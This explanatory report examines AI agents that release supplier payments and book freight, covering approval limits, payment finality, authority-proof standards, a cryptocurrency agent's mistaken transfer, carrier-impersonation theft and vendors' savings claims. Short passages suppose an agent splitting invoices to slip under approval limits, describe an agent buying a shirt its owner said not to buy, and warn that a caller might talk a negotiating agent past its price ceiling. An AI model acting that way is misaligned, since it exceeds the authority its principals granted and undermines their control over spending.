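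This is weak evidence that companies let agents release supplier payments on their own, because Visa would profit from the practice and pilots without names, amounts or error rates are hard to assess. Some companies may well be doing it without publicizing it, but a buyer who wants a proven example with stated limits should ask the vendor for one.

A company can get the same result from ordinary software settings, without buying a product described as autonomous. Sage Intacct's *Set up AP purchase invoice payment approvals* gives an example where approval levels start at $100, $2,000 and $10,000, and the software automatically approves anything under $100. Weel's customers can give an invoice an automatic payment date instead of putting it in a batch. Suppose the jam maker lets an agent build its batches and sets its lowest approval level at $10,000. A payment of $8,400, the average in Coupa's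 batches, would then go out without anyone approving its release.

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. If a batch contains 171 payments of $8,400, each is under a $10,000 limit, but together they total $1.4 million. An agent could also split a $30,000 invoice into four payments of $7,500, perhaps because it has learned that smaller payments go through faster. Limits per supplier and per day would catch both, as long as the payment software enforces them and the agent can't change them.

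When a payment needs approval, its size can determine who gives it. In Oracle's *Setting Up Approval Routing for Payment Batches*, a payment of 1,300 goes first to an approver with a limit of 1,000, then to one with a limit of 2,500. This works just as well when an agent prepares the payment, provided the agent can't log in as an approver.

### How the payment method changes the cost of a mistake

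The time available to stop a payment, and the chance of getting the money back, depend heavily on how the company pays.

| Method | Typical speed | When it becomes final | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| US batch transfer (ACH) | Same day to two business days | The sender can reverse some errors for five banking days | Good if the money is still in the account |
| Domestic wire | Usually the same day | When the money reaches the receiving bank | Depends on the recipient's cooperation |
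| Instant payment | Seconds, at any hour | Immediately | Depends on the recipient's cooperation |
| Card | Approval in seconds, settlement in days | After the period for disputes, often about four months | Good for duplicate charges and undelivered goods |
| Stablecoin | Seconds to minutes | When the network confirms the transfer | Poor unless the recipient cooperates |

Many routine business transfers in the United States go through the ACH network. Its rules let a sender reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a payment to the wrong recipient, but the reversal can fail if the recipient has already emptied the account. With a wire or an instant payment, the sender's bank can only ask for the money back.

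Cards give the buyer the most protection. The buyer can dispute a charge through the card network, and a company can issue a virtual card number for a single purchase. An example in Coupa's documentation shows virtual cards with a 30-day expiry and an invoice tolerance of 0%. With a card limited to $4,992, an agent couldn't pay the full $5,200 for the short delivery of replacement parts. But many suppliers refuse cards for large bills because of the fees, which at 2% or 3% would cost the jar supplier $120 to $180 on a $6,000 invoice.

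A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The fixed value removes most of the price risk of other cryptocurrencies but doesn't make a transfer reversible. Some issuers can freeze tokens, for instance when the police ask, but a freeze alone doesn't return the money to the sender.

A rough formula shows how much the method matters:

*expected loss from a mistake = amount × chance that nobody stops it in time × share not recovered*

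Suppose the agent pays the $6,000 jar invoice twice, staff notice 80% of duplicates by the next morning, and the company recovers half of any money already sent. If the bank sends the payment the next afternoon, staff can first cancel any duplicate they have noticed, so the expected loss is $6,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = $600. If the agent uses an instant payment, nobody can stop it, so the expected loss is $6,000 × 0.5 = $3,000, five times as much.

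These percentages are invented, and the share recovered depends on who received the money. A jar supplier that wants more orders will probably return a duplicate payment, whichever payment method the jam maker used. A stranger may not, so fast and final payments are most dangerous when the agent could send money to someone new.

The move to agents may also bring faster payment. Beery reports that traditional cross-border business payments can take two to five days to settle, while payments in agent pilots can take less than five minutes, and acknowledges that this leaves much less time to detect fraud or errors. A company can restore some of that time by having its software hold each batch for a few hours before release, a delay that matters little to a supplier that has already waited 30 days for its money.

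### Proof that an agent had authority

When an agent pays, the merchant and the payment network need to know that its owner allowed the purchase, which a valid login doesn't show. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using standing access to checkout that the shopper gave it weeks earlier. The retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider may all have accurate records, but none of those records connects the charge to the shopper's instruction.

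Payment companies are developing standards that attach the owner's limits to the payment. The standards rely on digital signatures. The signer's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact text of a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If someone later changes a limit in the record from $500 to $5,000, the check fails.

Suppose the jam maker wants an agent to buy 5,000 lids by Friday, for no more than $500, from either of two approved suppliers. No single standard covers everything Luitel thinks such a purchase needs, but together they could work roughly like this:

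1. **The purchasing manager approves the limits.** The agent's provider turns the instruction into conditions that software can check, and the manager confirms them.
2. **The provider signs a record of the authority.** It ties together the manager's account, this particular agent and this task. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, creates records that can show the approved limits. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent creates a tamper-resistant record of what the person authorised before the agent acts, according to PYMNTS.
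3. **Visa issues an agent token.** A payment token stands in for a card or account number. Visa issues this kind only after a verified business has authorised the agent, and ties it to whom the agent represents, what it may do and under what conditions, according to Visa's *Agentic AI can enable businesses to transact with intelligence and confidence*.
4. **The supplier checks the agent.** Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant confirm that it is dealing with an approved agent, and links that agent to the payment details.
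5. **Software checks the purchase before the money moves.** An order for $480 from an approved supplier passes, and one for $520 fails. Visa lists approved suppliers, spending limits, timing and usage rules among the conditions it can enforce at this point.
6. **Each company keeps its part of the evidence.** Luitel proposes that every record carry the same task reference, so that an investigator can connect the instruction, the order and the charge.

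AP2 also distinguishes between purchases with and without a person present. In the version Google introduced in September 2025, a manager who is present signs the final basket of goods. A manager who won't be present signs limits in advance, and the agent makes the purchase when it finds an offer within them. This advance signature is evidence that the manager accepted a range of possible purchases, but not that they saw the specific purchase the agent made.

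If every check passes, the supplier can show that this agent bought the lids under the manager's authority and within the limits, and that nobody altered the record afterwards. That would settle the dispute over the shirt. But the signatures would be valid even if the purchase was foolish, for example because the jam maker already had 40,000 lids in its warehouse or because the lids didn't fit the new jars.

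Software can also drop details when it turns an instruction into limits. The manager may ask for "lids for the new jars" and then approve a record that specifies only 5,000 lids, without noticing that it omits the jar size. Luitel therefore wants the provider to keep the original wording, so that an investigator can compare it with the limits. AP2 also doesn't specify who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

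For supplier invoices, proof of an agent's authority to pay can't replace the three-way match. An agent may be authorized to pay up to $6,000 for replacement parts, but that doesn't show that all 100 parts arrived. The jam maker could authorize the agent to pay only matched invoices. This would make the proof more useful, but its reliability would still depend on the match.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

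In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with full control of a cryptocurrency wallet, gave away a large holding by mistake. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent as a public experiment. He gave it about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and set it the goal of turning this into $1 million. The agent also had its own account on X. It was very different from a company's payables system because it had no invoices to match or approved suppliers to pay.

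Strangers created a cryptocurrency, LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying small amounts of LOBSTAR and sending them to people who asked for help. Then a user asked for 4 SOL, worth roughly $300, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent its entire holding of about 52.4 million LOBSTAR.

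Pash posted a retrospective on 23 February, according to HODL FM (2026). SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* summarises Pash's explanation. The agent's session had crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash kept the software from saving the agent's recent memory. After a restart, the agent still had its personality files and long-term notes, but it had lost the conversation that included its wallet balance and the origin of the gift. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to give away, then checked its balance. It mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the new purchase and sent them.

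Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives a different explanation, in which the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000. This looks like a misplaced decimal point. Pash's version is more convincing because the agent sent its whole balance, and a decimal error would have matched that amount only by coincidence.

The amount the agent meant to send is uncertain. SolanaFloor puts it at $300 to $320, in line with the request, but the agent posted that it had tried to send $4. It may have confused 4 SOL with $4 when it described the mistake.

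The reported losses vary much more:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $250,000 | Paper value in some reports and in the agent's own post |
| About $441,000 | Paper value in other reports |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient reportedly got for the tokens |
| Almost $550,000 | Paper value after the publicity had raised the price |

*AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* (Rabbit, 2026) gives the lowest paper value, $250,000, and ForkLog quotes the agent's post with a similar figure. SolanaFloor and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) both give $441,000. A paper value is the number of tokens multiplied by a recent price, so $250,000 implies about 0.48 cents per token and $441,000 about 0.84 cents. The reports probably used prices from different moments in a very volatile market.

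Neither price was available for a sale of this size. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for an average of less than 0.08 cents per token, because there were few buyers and each sale pushed the price down further. The agent would have faced the same shortage of buyers, so $40,000 is the better estimate of what it could have raised in a quick sale. A company that pays in dollars or stablecoins would lose the full amount of such a payment, because the recipient could spend all of it.

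A $500 limit per transfer, enforced by the wallet's software, would have prevented the transfer, but proof of authority wouldn't have, since Pash had given the agent control of the wallet. Pash had deliberately focused more on the agent's personality and desires than on guardrails, and wrote that developers should avoid telling agents what not to do.

An agent that pays invoices can also lose its memory. Suppose the jam maker's agent crashes after releasing half of Thursday's payments and restarts with its instructions but no memory of what it has paid. It may rebuild the whole batch and pay some suppliers twice. To prevent this, the agent should check each invoice's status in the payment system before paying it, and the system should reject any invoice it has already paid.

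## Quoting and booking shipments

An agent that books a truck creates a new debt, often within minutes, whereas one that pays a supplier settles a debt that someone has already agreed to. Soon after the booking, a driver the company doesn't know takes the goods away. A booking mistake that is free to fix at first may be expensive to fix a few hours later.

### From request to freight bill

C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker that manages about 37 million shipments a year, has built agents for almost every step of a booking. Suppose the jam maker asks it by email for the price of moving 22 pallets of jam to the supermarket's warehouse. According to *LeanAI*, a C.H. Robinson slide deck, an agent reads the email, gets a price from the company's pricing software and emails back a quote in about half a minute. Staff set each customer's pricing strategy in advance and give feedback on the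 quotes. The slides label this feedback "human in the loop", but it comes after the quote, so apparently nobody approves the individual price.

A broker takes some risk when it quotes because it names a price before it knows what a carrier will charge. If it quotes $2,000 and the cheapest suitable truck costs $2,100, it has to absorb the loss or go back on the quote.

When the jam maker emails the shipment request, another agent turns it into an order, using settings that account staff maintain. This agent also helps decide which shipments need a whole truck and which can go less-than-truckload (LTL), sharing a truck with other companies' freight, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*. The 22 pallets fill most of a trailer, so they need their own truck, while four pallets would probably go LTL.

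LTL carriers set their prices by freight class, a national code that reflects a shipment's weight and the space it takes up. According to C.H. Robinson, many shippers don't know the class of their goods and leave it out of their emails or get it wrong. Since 2025, an agent has worked out the class and passed it to the order agent. It did this for about 2,000 orders a day in its first few months. LTL specialists train it on types of freight it hasn't handled before.

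C.H. Robinson books appointments before it looks for a carrier, because convenient times attract better carriers. Software picks and requests a time, and once the appointment is confirmed, the load goes onto the board where carriers find work. Matching software then chooses the carrier that fits best and sends it an offer. If the appointment changes after a carrier has taken the load, an agent can rebook it and notify the carrier. Other agents track the truck, collect the delivery documents and handle the invoices.

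C.H. Robinson tells customers in *World's only Lean AI supply chain platform* that they can get a price and a booking confirmation within two minutes of a request. That leaves little time for human review, so some of these bookings are probably made without it.

| Step | Does it bind the broker? | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | No | Almost nothing |
| Quoting a price | Usually, once the customer accepts | Low before acceptance, then a loss or an annoyed customer |
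| Creating the order | Not towards a carrier | Low until a carrier has accepted the details |
| Choosing the mode | No | Low until a carrier accepts |
| Selecting and checking a carrier | No | Low until the carrier accepts |
| Agreeing the rate | Yes | A cancellation fee or a dispute |
| Booking appointments | Loosely | Low days ahead, high on the day |
| Tracking the load | No, unless someone changes the delivery address | Low for a wrong status, possibly the whole load for a wrong address |
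| Settling the freight bill | Yes | Depends on the payment method |

A dock worker, not an agent, hands over the goods, which is the hardest step to reverse. The worker usually relies on the carrier and driver details in the booking record.

### Coordination and the cases that go to people

C.H. Robinson (2026) says a program called the Always On Logistics Planner coordinates its agents across a shipment, from the quote to the invoice. The company counted more than 30 agents in October 2025 and "hundreds" by March 2026. It may have built many more between those dates or started counting smaller pieces of software as agents.

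Two agents divide the work of handling missed LTL pickups. When a shipment has no pickup confirmation, one agent phones the carrier to ask whether the truck collected it. If the carrier says yes and gives a time, the time goes into the tracking record. If the carrier says the goods weren't ready, a second agent works out what to do next, and staff handle exceptions. Agents now make 95% of these checks, according to C.H. Robinson (2026). Previously, when staff couldn't find out a shipment's status, they offered it to carriers again, and the second truck often found that the goods were still not ready or had already gone. An agent that misunderstands the carrier's answer could also cause a wasted trip.

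One agent can pass its mistakes to another. C.H. Robinson (2025) reported that in September 2025 one agent gathered 318,000 tracking updates from a single type of phone call and passed them to a second agent, which updated the company's records and arrival predictions. If the first agent records "Tuesday" when the driver said "Thursday", the second has nothing to check the day against, at least until the truck's location contradicts it.

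The company's largest claim concerns fourth-party logistics (4PL), in which one firm runs a customer's whole transport operation, including its dealings with other transport firms. Air Freight News' *C.H. Robinson unveils world's first AI tech* (2026) reports that the technology autonomously handles 92% of 4PL shipments from order to carrier payment, including the offer to a carrier, delivery and exceptions. Taken literally, the claim describes the highest of the four degrees of delegation, in which an agent also settles exceptions.

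The 92% figure doesn't cover C.H. Robinson's other shipments. The company knows its 4PL customers' sites, carriers and risk tolerance in detail, which makes their freight easier to automate than freight for a customer it doesn't know. It doesn't say whether a person handled any of the 92%, or who releases the carrier payments.

Three months later, its chief executive made a more modest claim. Bozeman (2026), in *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter*, wrote that closed ports, new tariffs and sudden surges in a customer's freight still require human judgement. Both statements can be true if the agents handle routine exceptions, such as a missed pickup, and people handle these disruptions.

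### The October 2026 agents for international freight

C.H. Robinson announced AI agents for ocean shipping, air freight and customs on 26 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The agents do more of the work in some of these areas than in others (Salivio, 2026, *C.H. Robinson expands AI into ocean, air & customs*).

Quoting is the most automated step. To price a shipment out of Shanghai, an agent first has to work out which of the city's two ports the customer means, because one is farther away and the route to it has a toll. The 43 terminals charge different fees, which change constantly, so another agent checks their websites every day and reads emailed fee notices. If the customer hasn't named a port, the system can suggest one based on the pickup point, how often ships sail and whether a truck, train or barge can get the goods there. The agents had produced more than 80,000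 ocean and air quotes by November. A misread fee notice could affect many quotes, since a terminal's fee goes into every quote that uses it.

Booking is less automated than quoting. The customer asks for the quote, but its suppliers usually make the bookings, and one customer may have 50 suppliers. After about ten years of using digital forms and data links, C.H. Robinson had automated only about 5% of ocean and air booking requests. Agents can now handle requests that used to need manual work, though the chief technology officer, Mike Neill, says the company has "more work to do automating all the steps". A booking mistake can also take longer to fix for sea freight than for road freight, because the next suitable ship may not sail for weeks.

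For US customs, agents split up and sort more than four dozen types of document, attach them to the right shipment, extract the data and look for anything missing. Customs brokers still do the validation and compliance work.

### Agents that negotiate with carriers

HappyRobot sells agents that work by phone, email and text message. It had more than 150 large customers by August 2026, according to FreightWaves' *HappyRobot Series C mints FreightTech's newest unicorn*. The broker Circle Logistics was one of the first. When a carrier calls Circle about a load, the agent describes the load, negotiates the rate, runs fraud checks and confirms the booking. Becker (2026), in *Circle Logistics x HappyRobot*, reports that Circle books 18% of its freight with "zero human touch", which means the agent makes those binding bookings alone. Becker works for HappyRobot and gives no figure for bookings that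 went wrong.

The agent does less at MODE Global, a larger broker. It answers the phone, describes the load and starts vetting the carrier before a person joins. Many callers have the wrong trailer or incomplete papers, so this step alone screens out a lot of calls. Staff still handle exceptions and relationships with carriers, according to HappyRobot.

HappyRobot has demonstrated a partly automated version. The agent checks the caller against federal records, sends a one-time code, finds a matching load and negotiates below a price ceiling that it never reveals, then passes the call to a senior employee. A broker that skips this handoff needs software that blocks any rate confirmation above the ceiling, in case a persistent caller persuades the agent to exceed it.

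Forkast reports that HappyRobot also claims its agents resolve more than 70% of interactions on their own. That is compatible with Circle's 18% figure, because many interactions don't end in a booking. DHL, for example, uses the agents to ask carriers where a truck is and when it will arrive.

*Digital unicorn* (Johnson, 2026) describes vendors constantly pressing freight companies to try agents, which the companies then buy for narrow uses. Circle fits this description only partly. It began using agents two years ago for calls from carriers and has since extended them to several departments, but more than four-fifths of its freight still involves a person.

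project44, which sells transport software to shippers, has an agent that chooses carriers for a route instead of a single load. It compares the shipper's contract rates with the market, runs small auctions and scores carriers on cost, transit time and reliability. Then it either recommends an award or makes it, depending on rules the customer sets. project44 (2026) draws the line according to how familiar the deal is. Within approved limits the agent can negotiate a renewal alone. For new carriers, additional routes and spot loads, it gives its analysis to the procurement staff, who decide. Customers can also start with recommendations only.

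project44 therefore sends spot loads to a person, while HappyRobot's agent at Circle negotiates and books loads one call at a time. Time probably explains much of the difference. A carrier on the phone will take another load if the broker hesitates, whereas a procurement department can usually think about an award overnight.

If HappyRobot's agent overpays by $100, the broker loses $100 once, but if project44's agent renews a route at a rate $100 too high, the shipper overpays on every load until someone notices. The shipper can then usually stop offering loads to that carrier, because it hasn't promised the carrier any volume.

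### Five errors in one booking

The jam booking, with invented amounts, illustrates how much such mistakes might cost. The broker has quoted the jam maker $2,000 and authorised its agent to pay a carrier up to $1,750, so the broker expects to earn at least $250.

The jam weighs 43,400 pounds, but the agent might swap two digits and record 34,400. The carrier would then send a truck that can take only 42,000 pounds, and the driver would discover the problem at the loading dock. The email asked for pickup "a week on Friday", so if the agent booked this Friday, the truck would arrive before the jam was ready. The agent might also overlook the supermarket's unloading fee, agree to pay the carrier $1,900, or choose a carrier whose trailer smells of fish from its last load.

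| Error | What could catch it early | When it otherwise surfaces | Late repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | A comparison with the jam maker's earlier orders | At loading | $200 to rearrange the load |
| Wrong date | The jam maker reading its confirmation | When the truck arrives | $250 for a wasted trip |
| Missed unloading fee | A list of charges at each warehouse | On the carrier's invoice | $150 |
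| Rate above authority | Software that blocks the rate confirmation | When someone matches the invoice | $150 |
| Unsuitable trailer | A question about the last load | At loading, or when the supermarket rejects the jam | $350 for a replacement truck |

If staff catch these errors before the carrier accepts the load, each takes a few minutes to fix. In the very unlikely case that they catch all five late, the repairs cost $1,100 and the broker loses $850 on the booking. If each error slips through once in 50 bookings, the average cost is $1,100 ÷ 50 = $22 per booking, or about 9% of the expected profit, which a broker could tolerate.

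On an LTL shipment, one misread number can make both the weight and the freight class wrong, since the class depends partly on weight and dimensions. The order would still look consistent, so the broker might not find out until the carrier measures the pallets. C.H. Robinson warns that a carrier may hold misclassified freight for inspection, send a new invoice and charge more.

An unsuitable carrier costs far more if it is a thief. If the jam is worth $60,000 and the broker has to cover it, one stolen load wipes out the profit from 240 bookings. Even one theft in 1,000 bookings costs an average of $60 per booking, almost three times as much as the five ordinary errors together. Insurance may pay for part of the loss, but *Finding the Best Defense to Protect Against Cargo Theft* (Wells, 2026) reports that some insurers have responded to cargo theft with higher rates, larger deductibles and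 new coverage terms.

### Theft by stolen carrier identity

In a fictitious pickup, a thief poses as a carrier and the warehouse hands over the goods. The scheme often starts with phishing messages and stolen passwords, which criminals use to intercept freight information and pose as real carriers (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Freight fraud*). The thief then accepts a load in the carrier's name. Thieves usually use a real carrier's federal registration number, an altered insurance certificate, fake driver credentials and an email address that resembles a genuine one (Snape, 2026, *AI, supply chain disruptions are fueling strategic cargo theft*).

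Verisk (2026), whose CargoNet service collects reports of cargo theft, warns that criminals are taking over carriers' real accounts, internet phone systems and logins to the platforms that brokers use for vetting, so some thieves no longer need a lookalike email address. A one-time code offers little protection if the thief controls the phone that receives it. Criminals can also change the delivery address after an honest carrier has collected the load, so a broker who checks only when choosing the carrier will miss the change.

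A careful human dispatcher compares several sources that one thief is unlikely to control at once. An agent could make most of these checks, but only if it has access to those sources.

| What a careful dispatcher checks | What an agent needs |
|---|---|
| The carrier's licence is active and its contact details haven't just changed | Current and past registration records |
| The caller really works for the carrier | A way to make a callback to the carrier |
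| The insurance is genuine and covers this load | An answer from the insurer, since anyone can alter a certificate |
| The load suits the carrier's usual routes, trailers and prices | The carrier's booking history |
| The driver, truck and trailer match the booking | A person or camera at the gate, and a way to stop the loading |
| A new delivery address comes from the customer | A lock on the address until the customer confirms the change |

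The gate check is important but the hardest to automate. FleetOwner's *Holiday-season cargo theft surges as thieves expand tactics and target high-demand freight* (2025) names slowing down at pickup and stricter verification as the most effective defences. An agent can still run the record checks on every load without rushing, which would help around public holidays, when short staffing and time pressure make impersonation easier, according to Verisk.

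An agent that answers at all hours may also create an opening for thieves. Of 273 thefts around the Labor Day holiday from 2021 to 2025, 71% occurred on the two working days on either side of the long weekend. Verisk links this pattern to the growing share of deceptive schemes, which require working phone lines and staff to talk to. Thieves could try to deceive a booking agent on a Sunday, although they would usually still have to wait for the warehouse to open.

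Losses from all kinds of cargo theft are rising even though the number of thefts is falling. Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) reports CargoNet's figures for the United States and Canada:

| January to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 2,755 | 2,072 |
| Estimated losses | About $517 million | $718.9 million |
| Average value stolen, where known | $261,115 | $448,456 |

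The 2025 loss is calculated backward from the reported 39% increase. Losses for all of 2025 came to nearly $725 million, according to Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026).

Fictitious pickups made up 25% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026). Total incidents fell by a third over the same period, to 547, so the percentages work out at roughly 137 reported fictitious pickups, down from nearly 150. Their share rose because other kinds of theft declined faster.

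### Documented failures and inferred risks

The published accounts of C.H. Robinson's, HappyRobot's and project44's agents contain no case of an agent booking a thief's truck or agreeing to a rate outside its authority. C.H. Robinson hasn't automated every step of an ocean booking, however, and HappyRobot describes exception handling as something AI "hasn't learned yet". The accounts also mention missing freight classes, missed pickups and duplicate trucks, but as problems from before agents took over the work.

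Carrier impersonation is a well-documented crime against brokers and shippers. Verisk reports that Manhattan prosecutors have obtained an indictment against a multi-state impersonation ring. The claim that AI booking agents will fall for the same tricks is an inference. It is fairly strong for forged certificates and hijacked email accounts, because agents receive the same documents and messages as dispatchers. There is less reason to think agents will be fooled more often than people, since tired dispatchers already accept a lot of forged paperwork.

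The theft figures can't settle this question because Claims Journal breaks CargoNet's incidents down by method, goods and place, but not by whether a person or an agent accepted the carrier. A broker that lost a load through its agent would have good reason not to publicise it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the agents are safe.

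## Checking the claimed savings

Companies that sell or run these agents publish savings much more readily than losses. All the main claims come from companies describing their own products or operations, and only one covers anything that went wrong.

| Claim | Who measured it | Baseline | Were errors counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice processing time cut by 50–75% | Deloitte, which built the agent | Up to 30 minutes per invoice | No |
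| $2,000 of staff time saved in a week, for about $27 in AI credits | Coupa, for an unnamed customer | Not stated | No |
| Price quotes in 32 seconds | C.H. Robinson | 15 to 30 minutes, according to its chief executive | No |
| Orders processed in 90 seconds | C.H. Robinson | "Days or hours" for manual work in general | No |
| 11% faster speed to market and 7% better on-time pickup | C.H. Robinson | Apparently shipments that AI didn't handle | Late pickups only |
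| Freight spending cut by 4.1% | project44, from "early deployments" | Not stated | No |

Deloitte's 30-minute baseline looks like a bad case rather than an average. A 75% cut from 30 minutes leaves seven and a half minutes, yet Deloitte describes the new processing time as "minutes or even seconds". An invoice that takes less than a minute after a 75% cut must have taken less than four minutes before. Deloitte also reports that the client needs 50% fewer full-time staff to process invoices, which is more useful because it measures labour. But the client moved people to other work, so its wage bill may not have fallen by as much. Deloitte doesn't say whether the count includes the Deloitte staff who review the agent's recommendations.

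C.H. Robinson's quote figure measures how long the customer waits. Its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, says in McKinsey's *The Exchange* that quotes used to take 15 to 30 minutes, but an employee may have worked for only a few of those minutes while the email sat in a queue for the rest. The shorter wait still has some value, since a customer who asks three brokers may take the first acceptable price. Bozeman's other figure, 600 hours a day saved by the order agent, is a better measure of labour savings. It equals the work of about 75 people on eight-hour shifts, at a company with almost 12,000 employees.

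The 4.1% cut in freight spending could be worth far more than any clerical saving. If the jam maker spends $1 million a year on freight, it would save $41,000. But freight prices move so much that the result depends on the baseline. C.H. Robinson (2026) reports that its truckload cost per mile, excluding fuel, was 29% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If the jam maker's rates rose by 29% and an agent then saved 4.1%, the jam maker would still spend about $1.24 million, or 24% more than the year before. If rates instead fell by 4.1%, an agent that had no effect could seem to have saved that much.

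On some of the routes where project44's agent finds above-market rates, the rate would have come down at the next annual bid anyway. The agent's savings on those routes should include only what the shipper saves by getting the lower rate sooner.

### C.H. Robinson's truckload analysis

The most detailed claim about outcomes comes from C.H. Robinson, which examined truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026 that went through two of its more mature agents, which handle orders and appointments. Speed to market for these shipments was 11% faster on average, and up to 23% faster. On-time pickups were 7% better on average, and up to 35% better. C.H. Robinson calls these relationships statistically significant, which means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that the agents caused the improvement.

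The agents may well have caused some of the claimed savings. An agent that processes an order sooner can request an appointment while the times carriers prefer are still free.

But the agents may also have handled easier shipments. An order from a regular customer, with a complete address and a warehouse that takes bookings online, suits an agent. An order with no weight, for a warehouse that answers only the phone, probably ends up with a person. Suppose 90% of easy loads and 70% of hard loads are picked up on time, whoever handles them:

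| Who handles the order | Easy loads | Hard loads | Picked up on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (1,000 loads) | 780 | 220 | 702 + 154 = 856 |
| Staff (1,000 loads) | 500 | 500 | 450 + 350 = 800 |

The agent's on-time rate is exactly 7% better than the staff's, although it made no difference to any load.

The same problem affects another C.H. Robinson result, that carriers book AI-recommended loads four times faster. The software recommends loads that suit the carrier, and the carrier would probably have booked many of those quickly anyway.

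Timing also complicates the comparison. If the agents handled a growing share of orders over the two years, their shipments come disproportionately from the later months, so anything else that changed over that period would affect the result. C.H. Robinson's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, describes trucks becoming scarcer towards the end of that year. In the company's managed-transport business, the average number of carriers it had to ask before one accepted a load rose from 1.2 to 1.3. It was therefore slightly harder to get a truck to arrive on schedule in late 2025, which could make the agents look worse than they are.

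The highest figures deserve less weight than the averages. An on-time rate can't exceed 100%, so a group of shipments that improved by 35% must have started at 74% or lower. C.H. Robinson doesn't say whether the shipments in this group shared a customer, a route or something else. If an analyst divides shipments into many groups, the best one will usually look impressive, partly by luck.

To isolate the agents' effect, C.H. Robinson could take every order an agent can handle and randomly assign half to the agent and half to staff. It would have to count each order in its original group, even if the agent later passed it to a person. Otherwise the agent's hardest cases would count against the staff. If splitting orders is impractical, the company could introduce the agent at different warehouses in random order and compare those that have it with those that don't yet. Either way, it should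 measure wrong weights, wrong dates and wasted trips as well as speed.

### The net saving at Coupa's customer

A claimed saving usually covers one or two terms of a longer sum:

*net saving = labour saved + discounts gained and delays avoided − software − review − correction − unrecovered losses*

Each term measures the change from the old process. Clerks also sometimes pay the wrong supplier, so only the agent's losses in excess of the clerks' losses count against it.

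In freight, avoiding delays can matter as much as saving labour. C.H. Robinson reports 42% fewer unnecessary return trips for missed pickups. If a broker had 100 such trips a month at $250 each, a 42% cut would save $10,500 a month, though the agents could be credited with the full amount only if they caused the whole reduction.

Coupa's figures are harder to put into the formula because they cover different periods. The 2,395 payments took five weeks, the $2,000 saving came in one week, and Coupa doesn't say how long the $27 in credits lasted. If all the figures come from one customer, as CFOtech reports, and the saving recurs every week, that customer makes about 479 payments a week and saves about $4.18 on each.

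That is believable as a labour saving. If a clerk costs $40 an hour, $2,000 pays for 50 hours, or just over six minutes per payment. PYMNTS says a person used to check each invoice against what the company had approved and group the payments by hand, which could easily take that long.

However, the saving is small next to the money at risk. Losing one average payment, about $8,400, would cancel just over four weeks of savings. If the agent caused one such loss in about every 2,000 payments, the customer would save nothing. If the $2,000 was a one-off, one lost payment would cost more than four times what the agent had saved.

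If the customer recovers half the money from wrong payments on average, it can afford about one wrong payment in 1,000. Without an error rate from Coupa, outsiders can't tell whether the agent makes fewer errors than that.

With invented but reasonable figures for the missing terms, a week might look like this:

| Term | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | $2,000 | Coupa |
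| Discounts and delays | $0 | Coupa gives no figure for this agent |
| AI credits | −$27 | Coupa, if they lasted one week |
| Subscription and set-up | −$500 | Assumed: $26,000 over a year |
| Extra review | −$120 | Assumed: three hours at $40 |
| Correction | −$200 | Assumed: five hours at $40 |
| Unrecovered losses | −$162 | Assumed: one extra $8,400 payment lost per year |
| **Net saving** | **$991** | |

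The customer still saves about half the advertised amount. The cost of the AI credits has little effect on this. Even if Coupa charged ten times as much for them, the customer would save more than $700 a week.

The labour term is less certain than it looks. Coupa says the saving let the customer's team focus on more important work, which suggests that the staff stayed. If so, whether the 50 hours freed each week are worth $2,000 depends on what the staff do with them.

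### What C.H. Robinson's filings show

Company filings are better evidence than announcements because auditors check the annual accounts. But filings cover the whole business, so they can show that costs fell without showing why.

C.H. Robinson's average headcount fell 11.5% in 2025, while its personnel expenses fell 5.9%, according to C.H. Robinson's annual report. Part of both declines came from the sale of its European trucking business. Its North American truck business avoids that problem:

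| North American truck business | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average headcount | 5,696 | 5,158 | −9.4% |
| Shipment volume | – | – | +1.0% |
| Personnel expenses | $669.6 million | $644.0 million | −3.8% |
| Operating income | $531.3 million | $621.8 million | +17.0% |

Each employee therefore handled about 11.5% more freight. The company also spent less on temporary workers, so it didn't simply replace employees with them. The gain looks real, but the headcount and volume figures come from management's discussion of the results, which auditors don't check the way they check the accounts.

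The 600 hours a day that Bozeman mentions equal about 75 jobs, so the order agent can explain only part of the 538-job reduction in the North American truck business. Other agents may account for many of the rest. But C.H. Robinson attributes the lower costs to "cost optimization efforts and productivity improvements", a phrase that also covers ordinary restructuring, and the truck business spent $10.2 million on severance and related costs in 2025.

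C.H. Robinson's operating income grew by $90.5 million, of which only $25.6 million came from lower personnel expenses. Most of the rest came from a wider gap between what customers paid and what carriers charged, which the company credits to better pricing and purchasing. For a broker, then, an agent that prices loads slightly better could be worth more than one that replaces a lot of clerical work, but small pricing errors could wipe out the labour saving.

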